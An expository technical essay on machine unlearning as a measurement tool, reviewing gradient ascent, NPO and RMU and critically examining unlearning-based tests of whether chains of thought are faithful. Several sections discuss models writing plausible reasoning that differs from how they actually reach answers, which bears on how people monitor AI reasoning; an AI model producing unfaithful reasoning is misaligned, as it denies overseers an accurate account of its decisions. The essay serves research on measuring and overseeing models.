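# Machine unlearning as a measuring instrument for model internals

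## What unlearning is and how it can serve as a measurement

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques that change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen information. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues recount in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that experts began proposing unlearning in about 2016 as a way to honour such a demand when a model had already trained on the data. With large language models, the aims widened to include removing copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about pathogens or cyberattacks.

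Researchers have since begun to use unlearning as a measurement. They make a model forget one thing, watch whether some other behavior changes, and infer whether that behavior relied on what the model lost. Such an experiment is an unlearning probe, and it follows the same logic as a gene knockout in biology. The method is appealing because a language model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can look up which stored facts a given answer draws on. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, for example, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) unlearn single steps of a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes.

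A toy example illustrates most of the difficulties of using unlearning as a measurement. In it, a model answers "yes" to the question "Is the Eiffel Tower in an EU country?", presumably by connecting the tower to Paris and Paris to France. An experimenter makes the model forget that the tower is in Paris and asks again. A changed answer suggests that the original answer depended on that fact, and an unchanged one suggests that it didn't, but this result alone isn't enough to establish either conclusion.

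### The forget set, the retain set and retraining

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights until it assigns high probability to the text in a training set $D$. Unlearning divides $D$ into two sets. The forget set $F$ holds the examples the model should forget, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ holds the rest, on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

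Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", give the strict definition. Training involves chance, so one dataset yields a whole distribution of possible models. Write $\Theta_S$ for the random model that results from training on a dataset $S$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for its distribution. Unlearning is exact if

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

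that is, if nobody could distinguish the unlearned model from one that trained on the retain set alone. It is approximate if the two distributions lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other, under a stated measure of distance. The distance may compare weights or it may compare behavior; the reference point is in either case the model retrained without $F$.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition trivially, so it is the exact standard. The resulting model is a never-taught reference, which shows what real absence of the information looks like. Retraining a large model usually costs far too much. *TOFU* (2024), a widely used benchmark, avoids the expense by using invented facts, in the form of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model learns them in a short round of extra training (fine-tuning) and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Repeating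 the fine-tuning without those authors gives the reference cheaply.

This does not work for the Eiffel Tower, because its location appears in countless documents. It is also unclear which documents belong in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues raise this problem for "Spiderman". Deleting every copyrighted image of him leaves photographs of people in costume, while deleting everything related to spiders, comic books, red and blue removes far too much. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The boundary of the forget set matters even more for a measurement than for a deletion request, because it determines what the experiment tests. If the forget set includes "the Eiffel Tower is a French landmark", the experiment no longer tests reliance on Paris.

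Many experiments therefore use a stand-in for the original training documents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which measures hazardous knowledge, used biology papers from PubMed as its forget set for biosecurity and Wikipedia text as its retain set. It did not establish which documents were the source of the model's knowledge. For the tower, the stand-in might be a few dozen sentences that place it in Paris.

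### How the main methods make a model forget

The four methods below fine-tune the trained model to minimize a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired state. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same probability under the original model.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It minimizes

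$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set, and so moves the weights in whatever direction makes "Paris" less probable after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Nothing tells it to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that on *TOFU* the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. They trace this to the size of the steps: in a simple classifier, an example that the model has already forgotten still pulls on the weights with undiminished force.

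Gradient difference adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set. In the notation of Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a common software framework for these methods, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

with $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ setting the strength of the two pulls. The weights move to make forget-set answers less probable and retain-set answers more so.

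Negative preference optimization (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, puts a brake on the ascent itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) updates the weights as gradient ascent does, but multiplies each example's gradient by $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than it was under the original model. In a logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting values grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, compared with linearly under gradient ascent. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers often add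 a retain-set term to NPO as well.

With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the settings that Dorna and colleagues try, the brake is weak, and an answer whose probability has fallen a thousandfold still gets about two thirds of the original push. A model never taught where the tower stands would be guessing, and might well give "Paris" more than this reduced probability. None of these losses includes the never-taught model, so they don't make the forgetting stop at its level. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, observed this overshoot in two small models, where every unlearned version gave the forgotten answer far less probability than a never-taught one did.

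Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes from the text and hands to the next. With $h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$, its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left\|h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left\|h_\theta^{(\ell)}(x) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(\ell)}(x)\right\|^2.$$

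Here $u$ is a random direction chosen once and $c$ is a scale. One part pushes activations on forget-set text towards the random vector, and the other keeps activations on retain-set text where they were in the original model, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes. An early version, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, steered towards the difference between the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice in a subject and those for one that calls it an expert. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that, in the limit, RMU collapses all forget-set activations to a single point. The experimenter picks the layer, and the training signal runs backwards from there into earlier layers, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. Dorna and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers keep their old weights but receive noise whenever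 the text is about the tower, so anything they would have done with the fact fails too.

### Three tools for finding what is left

A model that no longer says "Paris" may still hold the fact, and three tools recur in the search for it.

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a piece of information, such as the tower's city, from a model's activations at one layer. (It has nothing but the name in common with an unlearning probe.)
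- The logit lens applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations of a middle layer, and so shows what the model would say at that depth.
- A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the forgotten items and measures whether other forgotten items come back. Kaleem compares the gain with that from fine-tuning on people the model had never learned about, since some improvement comes from practice with the format alone.

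### From forgetting to reliance

An unlearning probe infers mechanism from behavior. The experimenter makes the model forget $X$, sees behavior $B$ change, and concludes that $B$ relied on $X$. If $B$ does not change, the experimenter may be tempted to conclude that $B$ did not rely on $X$. Together, these two inferences require four assumptions.

1. *Unlearning hit the target.* Training against one sentence may teach the model to avoid that sentence only. *TOFU* warns that an algorithm may alter a model's output just around a particular query, and a model that no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" could still complete "The most famous tower in Paris is". Efficacy, the amount by which unlearning lowered the model's expression of its target, therefore needs measuring on rewordings as well.
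2. *It removed the fact, or at least blocked it on every route that the behavior uses.* The model may stop naming the city while an inner step from the tower to Paris to France goes on as before. Such suppression is common: Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little further fine-tuning brought supposedly forgotten material back.
3. *It damaged nothing else that the behavior needs.* Pushing down the word "Paris" may also loosen the model's hold on France, or on what the EU is. The answer would then change although it had never depended on the tower's city. Bogen and colleagues note that such side effects can reach seemingly unrelated facts and are hard to predict. The experimenter needs specificity, meaning that behavior on everything else stays the same, and can check it with questions such as "Is France in the EU?" and "Is the Colosseum in an EU country?"
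4. *The model had no other way to the same answer.* It may have stored "French landmark" directly alongside the tower. It may also be guessing, and "yes" is a good guess about a famous European-sounding monument.

Depending on which assumption fails, the test can overstate or understate reliance. Collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that unlearning was not aimed at, can change the answer and so look like reliance. A missed target, an open inner route or a spare route can leave the answer unchanged even when the model does rely on the knowledge. Tutek and colleagues give nearly the same list of possible reasons for their own unchanged answers: unlearning may have missed the real reasoning path, the model may have had several valid paths, or the path it wrote down may not have been the one it used. They conclude that the share of changed answers is a lower bound on true reliance, which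 holds only if collateral damage did not cause the changes.

An unlearning probe detects only the information a model needs for an answer, so "relied on" has a narrower meaning here than "used". If the model uses both Paris and "French landmark", and either would be enough to produce the answer, then unlearning Paris leaves the answer unchanged even though the model was using it.

### Three quantities that a study may mean to measure

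Suppose all four assumptions hold. It is still open what the experiment has measured, because "the model without the fact" can mean three things.

An unlearning experiment could address three different questions. The first is about training: what the model would do if it had never seen the data. Retraining without the data answers this. The second is about mechanism: what the present model does without information that its weights now hold. Retraining doesn't settle this, because a model can learn other ways to produce the same behavior while it is being retrained. The third is what the model does when it still holds the fact but is kept from stating it.

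The Eiffel Tower example shows how these differ. Let the forget set be every sentence that places the tower in Paris. A model retrained without those sentences is still trained on text saying that Gustave Eiffel was a French engineer and that visitors pay in euros, so it may well answer "yes". The existing model could always use the fact that the tower is in Paris and perhaps never learned to rely much on those clues, so it may fail to answer "yes" once that fact is removed from its weights. A model that has only learned to refuse the question "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" can still use the fact to answer "yes". The correct result therefore depends on which kind of unlearning a study is after, and a study that does not specify this can report any of the three results as the effect of "unlearning".

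To address this confusion, Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of training influence, judged against a retrained model, and to use separate names for refusal, suppression and the editing of facts. They object largely to how unlearning is scored. Benchmarks often count a model as having forgotten when it fails to produce the reference answer, so a model that refuses everything gets the best score. A retrained model would often give a partly correct answer, so the refusing model can score better than the retrained model it is supposed to match.

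Researchers disagree about how to classify the familiar methods. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), classifies them by intention, with gradient ascent and NPO aiming to remove knowledge and RMU aiming to suppress its effects. Yoon and colleagues classify them by what they guarantee, putting gradient ascent and NPO under suppression of output likelihood and RMU under obfuscation of internal representations. The guarantee matters more than the aim for measurement, and *SoK* also discusses findings that methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice work like suppression.

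The position paper's idea that bears most directly on measurement is the derived capability, a competence that comes at least partly from the forget set but extends beyond the examples in it. Its main case is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Blocking those solutions is easy, but under the paper's definition, unlearning must also remove the general skill in mathematics that the model got from them, to exactly the extent that the retrained model lacks it. Poisoned training data are a similar case, since the harm lies in a hidden behavior that the data induce and not in the text itself.

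An unlearning probe tests whether the EU answer, which is not in the forget set, derives from something that is. $B$ must therefore stay out of the retain set as well. If the retain set contains questions about which monuments stand in EU countries, fine-tuning will keep the answer at "yes" whatever the model has lost, and the answer will appear independent because of the fine-tuning.

Yoon and colleagues discuss several fair objections to the strict definition. One is that nobody will retrain a frontier model to settle terminology. They reply that a stated proxy is enough, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. Another is that a retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer because other documents contain it. They accept this as correct behavior if the remaining data support the answer. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella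 term, provided that qualifiers tie each use to a guarantee and a reference model. The broad usage is probably too settled to reverse, but unlearning used as a probe does need such qualifiers.

### What a changed or unchanged answer means

For the quantity that most unlearning probes are after, the present model without its stored fact, the four possible results read as follows.

| | The EU answer changes | The EU answer stays "yes" |
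|---|---|---|
| **Unlearning removed the fact** | The answer relied on the tower being in Paris, if other knowledge is intact | The answer did not need the fact: the model had another route, or guessed |
| **Unlearning only suppressed the fact** | The block reached a route that the answer uses, or it damaged something else; the weights still hold the fact | Nothing follows: the model may still be using the fact without saying it |

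Suppression thus weakens the evidence from a changed answer much less than the evidence from an unchanged one. If RMU turns the activations about the tower into noise and the EU answer changes while the answers about France and the Colosseum stay the same, the experimenter has decent evidence that the EU answer relied on the fact about the tower. This holds even if a relearning test later shows that the fact is still in the weights, which might count as a failure of unlearning under privacy law. An unchanged answer, however, is informative only if the model really could not access the fact.

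Guessing complicates both columns. Suppose the experimenter repeats the test on 100 landmarks, all in EU countries, and that a model with no idea where a landmark stands says "yes" seven times in ten. Even if every answer relied entirely on the landmark's city, and unlearning removed every city cleanly, only about 30 answers would change. An experimenter who ignored guessing would wrongly conclude that the answers relied only weakly on the cities. A never-taught reference gives the rate of lucky guesses to compare against. Without one, the experimenter can at least use questions with more than two possible answers, or track how far the probability of "yes" falls.

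## Unlearning single reasoning steps to test whether a chain of thought is faithful

A language model often answers hard questions better if it writes out its reasoning first. People who monitor models would like to use this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, as a record of how the model reached its answer. But a model may reach its answer in some other way and write a plausible justification alongside it. A chain is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Tutek and colleagues test for this with a method called Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR). They make the model forget the content of one sentence of its reasoning, then ask it the question again.

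### Why they change the weights and not the text

Many earlier tests edit the chain of thought. In the add-mistake test, another model inserts an error into one sentence of the chain, and the original model then answers with the corrupted chain in its prompt. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful.

One question in OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, asks what an electrical path must be for a computer to operate. The options are magical, closed, broken and open. Suppose a model writes that a computer needs power, that power needs a complete path, and that the answer is therefore "closed". If an experimenter deletes the sentence about complete paths from the prompt, the fact is still in the weights, so a model that relied on it can supply it again and answer "closed". If the experimenter writes "incomplete path" instead, the model may answer "open" just because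 it follows its prompt.

Tutek and colleagues conclude that editing the text of the chain measures contextual faithfulness, which is how well the answer fits the chain in the prompt. They want to measure parametric faithfulness, which is how closely the chain matches the information in the weights that produces the answer, so they have to intervene on the weights.

### The procedure

1. The model writes a chain of thought and picks an answer letter with the chain in its prompt. It also picks a letter from the question alone. FUR keeps the question only if the two answers agree, since otherwise the model presumably reasoned differently in the two cases.
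2. Software splits the chain into sentences, which serve as the steps. Steps with fewer than two content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers) drop out. Most of these are stray list numbers.
3. The experimenter unlearns one step, $r_i$, in five iterations of a single weight update each.
4. The altered model gets the question and the options without any chain, and picks a letter. The experimenter then goes back to the original model and repeats the procedure with the next step.

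The unlearning method is NPO, the version of gradient ascent with a brake, plus a term that holds the model in place elsewhere:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(r_i) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the altered model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The retain set $R$ consists of four steps from the chains for other questions. The loss uses only the content words of a step, because in early trials the models often lost the ability to write out reasoning.

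FUR updates only the second matrix of each multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small two-matrix network in every transformer layer. Earlier research had located much of a model's factual memory in these matrices. Tutek and colleagues also tried ROME and MEMIT, two methods that edit facts directly, but both need facts in a rigid format, and their edits carried over poorly to rewordings.

Since the final prompt contains no reasoning, any effect on the answer must come from the weights. This is the main strength of the design, but it also limits FUR to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. FUR can't assess chains that lead the model to a different answer, and those may be the ones that a person monitoring the model most wants to check.

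### Efficacy, specificity and two scores

FUR needs evidence that the unlearning worked and that it did not do much else. For the first, Tutek and colleagues take the probability that a model $M$ assigns to the step, given the question and the earlier steps:

$$p_M(r_i) = \frac{1}{T}\prod_{j=1}^{T} p_M(r_{i,j} \mid \text{question, earlier steps}, r_{i,<j}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the step. With $M^{(i)*}$ for the model after unlearning step $i$, efficacy is the relative fall in this probability:

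$$E^{(i)} = 1 - \frac{p_{M^{(i)*}}(r_i)}{p_M(r_i)}.$$

They want the step to become an unlikely but still possible line of reasoning, so they do not aim for an efficacy of 1. That would give the sentence zero probability, which would mean damaged fluency.

It is not quite clear how large a change a given efficacy represents. The paper calls the probability "length-normalized", but the factor $1/T$ cancels in $E$, so the formula gives the relative fall in the probability of the whole sentence. For a sentence of 20 tokens, a 44% fall then requires a fall of only about 3% per token. If the probability was instead averaged over tokens, as the name suggests, 44% is a much larger change.

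Specificity is the share of answers that stay the same on a held-out set $D_S$ of 20 other questions from the same dataset:

$$S = \frac{1}{|D_S|}\sum_{k=1}^{|D_S|} \mathbb{1}[y_k = y_k^*].$$

They also check accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for a sample of the altered models. For each model and dataset, they choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, that gives the highest efficacy while specificity still rounds to at least 95%. On average, about one held-out answer in 20 could therefore change.

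The hard score asks whether any step in the chain changes the answer when the model forgets it:

$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, r_i \text{ such that } y \neq y^{(i)*}\big].$$

The soft score applies to one step and records how much probability the original answer lost:

$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*}).$$

### What the experiments found

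The study covers four instruction-tuned models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. The questions, about 230 per dataset, come from OpenbookQA, ARC-Challenge (harder school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and a test of whether statements about sports are plausible.

Efficacy ranged from 19 to 72% and specificity from 95 to 99.5%. Between 22 and 71% of the chains had at least one step whose unlearning changed the answer. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, this share was higher than with the add-mistake test. Unlearning a single step changed the answer less often, in 8 to 32% of cases, so a typical chain contains a few steps that affect the answer and several that don't.

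Across runs with different learning rates, efficacy and the hard score had a correlation of 0.935, so runs that unlearned the reasoning steps more thoroughly also tended to change the model's answer more often. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful.

They also had the altered models write new chains. When the answer had changed both with and without a chain, a judge model found that the new chain supported a different answer 67 to 94% of the time. This shows that the change affects more than which letter the model picks, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness because the comparison only included cases where the new chain ended in a new answer.

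Fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with the field, rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the soft score, at 0.15, or 0.27 without the steps whose unlearning had raised the answer's probability. The sample left out steps with little effect in either direction, which should have made a relationship easier to see. But each step was rated only once, and noise in single ratings lowers a correlation. Tutek and colleagues conclude that a step can matter to the model without looking important to a person. The correlation would also be low if FUR were invalid, however, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

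They treat the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness. This assumes that the changed answers came from a valid intervention, which is the main point of dispute.

### Steps that state the answer

A chain of thought usually ends by stating the answer, as in "So the correct answer is (B) closed". Making that sentence less likely may also make "closed" or "B" less likely as an answer, whatever the model's reasons were. The filter for short steps doesn't remove such sentences, and Tutek and colleagues don't otherwise exclude them. In one of their examples, the steps whose unlearning lowers the prediction's probability include one that simply states the prediction.

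It is hard to tell how much this matters. The model answers the final prompt with a letter, and making a sentence in the chain less likely does not necessarily make a letter less likely after a different prompt. But the hard score needs only one step to change the answer, and nearly every chain has a step that names the chosen option. Many chains also go through the options one by one and name the chosen option several times. Recalculating the score without the steps that name the chosen option would settle the question with almost no extra computation, because the experiments have already unlearned each step separately.

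### How many changes would occur by chance

Even with a specificity of 96%, unlearning a step can change the answer by chance. Suppose it changes the answer to the question only as often as it changes a held-out answer, in 4% of cases. If these changes are independent across the $n$ steps of a chain, the share of chains with at least one change is $1 - S^n$, where $S$ is the specificity. This is about 18% for five steps and 28% for eight. The actual chains average 6.2 to 8.5 steps, depending on the dataset.

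Tutek and colleagues don't give such a baseline, so the one below is a rough calculation from their figures for specificity and average chain length. Each cell shows the percentage of chains whose answer changed, with the chance baseline in brackets.

| | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40 (13) | 44 (17) | 29 (11) | 31 (31) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 (14) | 69 (27) | 65 (19) | 71 (23) |
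| Mistral-7B | 40 (25) | 60 (18) | 45 (28) | 48 (27) |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 (4) | 46 (5) | 54 (17) | 22 (14) |

On average, the answer changed in 48% of chains, compared with 18% by chance. LLaMA-3-8B's result on StrategyQA was no higher than the baseline, while Phi-3's results on the science questions were far above it.

The independence assumption probably sets the baseline too high, which makes FUR look worse than it should. Unlearning a single step changed LLaMA-3-8B's answer 20% of the time on ARC-Challenge. If these changes were independent, about 82% of chains would have had at least one, but only 40% did. The changes cluster in certain questions, presumably those where the model's answer was already unstable. If accidental changes cluster to the same degree, this model's baseline falls from 13% to about 4% on ARC-Challenge and from 31% to about 10% on StrategyQA. Tutek and colleagues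 also point out that some held-out questions may depend on the unlearned step, in which case specificity overstates the damage.

Other features of the calculation also understate the unintended damage from unlearning. The specificity figures are averages over all five iterations, and the damage is probably greater after the last one. The held-out questions come from the whole dataset, but unlearning a sentence about electrical paths is likely to do the most harm to questions about electricity, including the one under test.

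Comparing single steps avoids the independence assumption. Unlearning a step changed the answer to its own question in 8 to 32% of cases and the answer to a held-out question in 0.5 to 5%. For every combination of model and dataset, the rate for the step's own question was at least three times the held-out rate, and for Phi-3 on the science questions it was more than 30 times. General damage to the model therefore can't explain most of the changes.

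Unlearning a reasoning step could still change the model's answer through local damage. Tutek and colleagues reply that specificity and MMLU scores hold up, and MMLU accuracy did barely move (from 63.9 to 63.8% for LLaMA-3-8B). But MMLU covers so many subjects that harm to one small topic would hardly show in the average, and gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues have since added the missing comparison with sham unlearning in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They found that unlearning irrelevant knowledge or shuffled words also produced substantial faithfulness scores.

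A related method includes controls of this kind. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged and use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They run the model on a question with and without its chain of thought and find the features that are active in both runs when the model commits to an answer. They then subtract those features and measure how far the answer's probability falls. As controls, they subtract the same number of random features that were not active in both runs, and in one version they also match the size of the change. Subtracting the shared features had large effects, while the controls had effects close to zero, so a big disturbance in general doesn't explain the result.

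### Stronger unlearning and wavering answers

The correlation of 0.935 is less informative than it looks because a higher learning rate raises both efficacy and damage. The runs for Phi-3 on OpenbookQA, with 30 questions each, show the two rising together. The last column uses the same chance calculation as before.

| Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Chains with a changed answer (%) | Chance baseline (%) |
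|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| 13 | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| 39 | 99 | 47 | 5 |
| 71 | 93 | 77 | 46 |
| 77 | 81 | 90 | 82 |
| 81 | 49 | 93 | over 99 |

In the first three rows, the share of changed answers nearly triples while specificity hardly moves. That supports Tutek and colleagues' reading, or at least excludes general damage as the cause. In the last two rows, damage alone could explain the result. A model that changes half of its unrelated answers has lost more than one reasoning step, yet its hard score still indicates almost perfect faithfulness. A correlation over all the runs mixes these two cases. Restricting it to runs with high specificity would make it more convincing, and it would be better still to also compare unlearning real steps with equally strong unlearning of irrelevant ones.

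The scores also depend on how confident a model is in its answers. Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer most often, in 64 to 71% of chains, although its efficacy was only 29 to 37%. Mistral-7B had an efficacy of 51 to 72% and changed its answer in 40 to 60% of chains. This difference does not establish that the smaller Llama model writes more faithful chains. Without a chain, it got exactly half of the sports questions right, which is chance level for two-choice questions, and a model with little confidence in its answer can change it after only a slight disturbance.

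The soft score has the same weakness, because a given change in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 about five times as far as a probability of 0.95. Measuring the change in log-odds directly would reduce the problem, as would comparing questions on which the models began equally confident.

### Chains that leave out a hint

The best-known evidence against the faithfulness of chains of thought comes from hint tests. An experimenter adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A. If the model switches to A and its chain doesn't mention the professor, the experimenter counts the chain as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small models with three kinds of hint, and at least 80% of the chains were labelled unfaithful in every setting. They then applied FUR to the same chains.

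FUR classified 57 to 97% of the chains from Llama-3.2-3B as faithful, but only 0 to 55% of those from Gemma-3-4B. The percentages for LLaMA-3-8B were mostly high, like those for Llama-3.2-3B, but many of its chains were empty or broken after the hint, so no setting had more than 34 usable chains and one had none.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete chains as unfaithful. A short text can't list every influence on an answer, and a chain that omits one influence may describe others correctly. They show that Gemma mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 sampled chains about 90% of the time, though sampling more chains helped little when the hint was metadata or a visual marker. A hint test checks whether the chain omits an influence, while FUR checks whether the answer depends on something in the chain, so a chain can fail the hint test and still pass FUR.

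They also describe Gemma as more sensitive than the Llama models to the text of the chain and less sensitive to unlearning. They measured sensitivity to the text with the filler test, which replaces the chain with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. Their counts support only the claim about unlearning. Gemma scored lower than Llama-3.2-3B on FUR in all nine settings, but higher on the filler test in only three.

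The gap may have a simpler explanation. With the answer hidden in metadata, Gemma switched on 96% of the questions in ARC-Easy, an easier set of school science questions, and Llama-3.2-3B on 7%. Llama was probably least sure about the few questions on which it switched, so unlearning would easily switch it back. Gemma seems to have taken the answer from the prompt, and unlearning can't remove a hint that is still there. Gemma's results with the visual marker fit this explanation. It switched least often with that hint, on 3% of the ARC-Easy questions, and its FUR score was highest, at 55%. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets. If this is right, Gemma's low scores are correct, and part of Llama's high scores reflects its uncertainty about the answers.

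Gemma also forgot less of each step than Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, where efficacy was 13 to 18% for Gemma and 30 to 37% for Llama. When Zaman and Srivastava tried higher learning rates on Gemma, its FUR score reached 100% on all three datasets, while specificity fell to between 31 and 70%. The FUR score had also risen in the damaged Phi-3 models.

### Training on one measure and watching the others

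In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced FaithMATE, a framework for testing whether different faithfulness measures change together when a model is trained. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question, and the researchers rank them by one faithfulness measure. They then train the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer the best to the worst. Afterwards, they score it on five contextual measures and a version of FUR.

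Their version adds a graded score, the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer:

$$\mathrm{ff}_{\mathrm{cont}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[y \neq y^{(i)*}\big],$$

with $n$ the number of steps. This is an improvement on the hard score, since a long chain no longer gets more chances to pass, and the chance baseline is simply $1 - S$.

Training on a contextual measure raised the FUR score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on FUR raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenbookQA and in 23 of 25 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. The gains were small. On OpenbookQA, training on FUR raised the FUR score by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on the filler test raised it by 0.040. Sun and colleagues recommend FUR as the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. But FUR takes about 20 minutes per question on a data-center GPU,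 while the filler test takes 0.04 seconds.

The measures overlap less on individual chains. Of the 20 cases in which FUR scores improved most, only one to three were also in the top 20 for each contextual measure. In the training data, FUR and a contextual measure ranked the same chain best 15 to 25% of the time. Random picks from 40 chains would match 2.5% of the time, so the measures have something in common, but they usually rank different chains best.

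Sun and colleagues say they are testing whether the measures agree, not whether they are valid. Measures can agree for a reason other than faithfulness. A model that only weakly favors an answer will tend to change it after an error in its chain, the loss of the chain, or a change to its weights. All the scores would then rise together, regardless of how the model reached its answer. The study's base models show some sign of this. Qwen2.5-7B had 79% accuracy and a FUR score of 0.14 on OpenbookQA, compared with 62% and 0.39 on the harder LogiQA. Gemma's accuracy fell from 83% to 50% and its FUR score rose from 0.21 to 0.51. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, scoring 0.22 on both datasets despite a similar loss of accuracy.

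A measure can also seem to track causes without doing so. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap in active features between runs with and without a chain of thought, which seems a natural sign of faithfulness. They then compared this overlap with the effect of removing the shared features. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

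### Testing the measures against known reasons

Agreement with other measures would mean more if researchers knew that those measures were right. To check a measure directly, one needs models whose reasons are known, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, construct some. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, edits a model's knowledge in two ways that lead to the same answer. One edited model takes the singer Rihanna to be a researcher and the other takes her to be a lawyer. Both answer "no" when someone asks whether she is a singer, but each for its own reason. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for one model and an unfaithful one for the other. A measure's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher:

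$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{F}(u) > \mathcal{F}(v)\big],$$

where $u$ is the faithful explanation in a pair, $v$ the unfaithful one and $Z$ the set of pairs. Guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers tested seven measures on two models and four tasks, and none was significantly better than guessing in all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable measure, which rewords the chain and checks that the answer stays the same, scored above 0.5 in all eight, but significantly so in only five. The filler test scored 0.82 on fact-checking with a Qwen model but 0.28 with a Gemma model. The add-mistake test stayed between 0.41 and 0.60. The benchmark may be responsible for some of these failures. The researchers checked their edits by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation in each pair was the less surprising one to the edited model,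 and on the analogy task this was true for fewer than half of the pairs. But the edits worked well on fact-checking, and the measures still disagreed there.

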